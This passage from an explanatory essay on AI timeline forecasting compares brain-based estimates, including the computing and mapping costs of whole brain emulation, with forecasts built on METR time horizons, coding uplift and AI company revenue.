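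Marblestone's own timeline is roughly ten years. He explained that language models seem "weirdly different" from the brain, and that he would be more confident in them if they looked more like it. He called this an intuition and did not claim that language models can't succeed. Byrnes is more definite. According to a summary of *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that impressive benchmark results hide large gaps in today's models' ability to plan and carry out long projects on their own. METR's measurements show these gaps narrowing quickly in software, but don't cover projects that last months or years.

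### Copying a whole brain

Whole brain emulation requires far more neuroscience than the other approaches. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines it as a computer model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. Researchers would have to record the brain's activity, map its structure and build a model that reproduces both. An emulation of an adult wouldn't need training, because a good enough scan would already include what the person had learned.

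The computing power needed to run a brain emulation depends heavily on its level of detail. In Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study, a model of spiking neurons takes about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a model of the cells' electrical behaviour about 10²², and one that adds the chemistry of metabolism about 10²⁵. Better learning algorithms don't help much, because the modeller has to reproduce a particular brain. If only cheaper hardware helps, and the price of computing halves every two and a half years, each order of magnitude delays emulation by about eight years. The forecasts for the least and most detailed of these models then differ by nearly 60 years.

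According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main barrier to better brain emulations is a shortage of good experimental data. Hardware is currently a lesser obstacle. Researchers still can't reproduce the behaviour of the worm *C. elegans* from its wiring diagram, which shows how its 302 neurons connect but not how strong each synapse is or how every cell responds to its inputs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded any animal's entire brain at the level of single neurons.

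Mapping has advanced much faster. Researchers now have a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses (*Research Report*, 2025). They have also mapped part of the mouse's visual cortex (Allen Institute, *How far are we from a human brain simulation*). *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* estimates that mapping cost about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and projects that the cost will fall towards $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $86 billion.

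Most of the cost of mapping a brain comes from paying people to correct errors in the map. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons reports a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and keep 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and correcting errors by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Marblestone told Patel that E11 Bio, a group he works with, hopes to reduce the total to the low tens of millions of dollars by using optical microscopes, which also let researchers identify molecules at the synapses. A human brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons, so mapping one at E11 Bio's target cost per neuron would still cost tens of billions of dollars.

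Large simulations are already possible without complete data. In November 2025, the Allen Institute announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Researchers ran it on Fugaku (Dueweke, 2025), a supercomputer that reached about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020. That speed is several times the top of Carlsmith's range for a whole human brain, but the simulation was built to study biology in detail, not to do a mouse's tasks with as little computation as possible. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* compares 12 landmark simulations and finds that they modelled connections well, but that researchers had done little to check the simulations' behaviour against real animals.

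Emulation seems unlikely to be the first route to transformative AI. Zanichelli and colleagues think a faithful emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a bee, is increasingly plausible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's. Marblestone thinks that if transformative AI arrives within the next few years, even the work of mapping brains won't have much effect on it.

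Emulating small animals could still help forecasters by directly testing which biological details matter. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* (2025) proposes collecting wiring diagrams, molecular data and recordings from the same small brains, then finding out what a faithful emulation can leave out. If a simple model of each neuron reproduced a fly's behaviour, the case for very high estimates of brain FLOP/s would be much weaker, though human neurons might still need more detail than a fly's. If such experiments narrowed Carlsmith's range from four orders of magnitude to one, they would remove about ten years of uncertainty from the neural-network anchors at 3.6-fold growth, or about five at 10.7-fold.

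### Forecasts that leave out the brain

Many recent forecasts start from what AI can already do. In July, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reviewed the year's evidence.

His seven main exhibits include AI companies' revenue, METR time horizons and the share of code that AI writes, and none is an estimate of the brain's computing power.

The AI Futures Project bases its model partly on METR's measurements. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The automated coder is a milestone in AI research, and transformative AI would probably come later.

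To get a date, the forecaster has to decide how long a task an AI must complete before it counts as an automated coder. Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years to one, measured at 80% reliability, after seeing how well a new model performed. If the length of task an AI can complete doubles every four months, this brings the date forward by only about six months. The larger difficulty is that nobody knows whether completing tasks of any particular length is enough.

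Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since added two other measures. One is coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo puts it at about 2, expects an automated coder to correspond to an uplift of about 20, and assumes that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The other measure is revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. The forecaster extrapolates that relationship to the revenue they expect a company with an automated coder to earn.

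These forecasts replace uncertainty about the brain with uncertainty about how today's measurements relate to future abilities. Wiblin points out that METR's tasks are mostly well-specified software problems, which AI is unusually good at, and that programming is only part of AI research. The people who set the human times were also new to the code, so an experienced employee might have been much faster. A 50% success rate is far too low for a company that wants to replace its staff. Estimates of coding uplift depend heavily on employees' impressions, and revenue also depends on prices and how much computing power companies devote to customers.

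An estimate of the brain's computing power can still indicate roughly how much more efficient training could become, which these trends can't. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the largest training run so far has used 500 times as much computation as a person uses to reach adulthood. At 10¹³ FLOP/s the ratio is 50,000, and at 10¹⁷ it is only 5. The comparison leaves out the head start that evolution gives a baby, but it is evidence about the limits of algorithmic progress, which Cotra had to guess.

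An estimate of the brain's computing power can also help forecast how many AI workers the world's chips could run. Computers totaling 10²¹ FLOP/s could run a million human-level systems if each needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 100 million if each needed 10¹³, and only 10,000 if each needed 10¹⁷. The number of systems makes a large difference to how quickly human-level AI could transform the economy after it is first built. Once such a system exists, though, its developers can measure how much computation it uses instead of estimating it from the brain.
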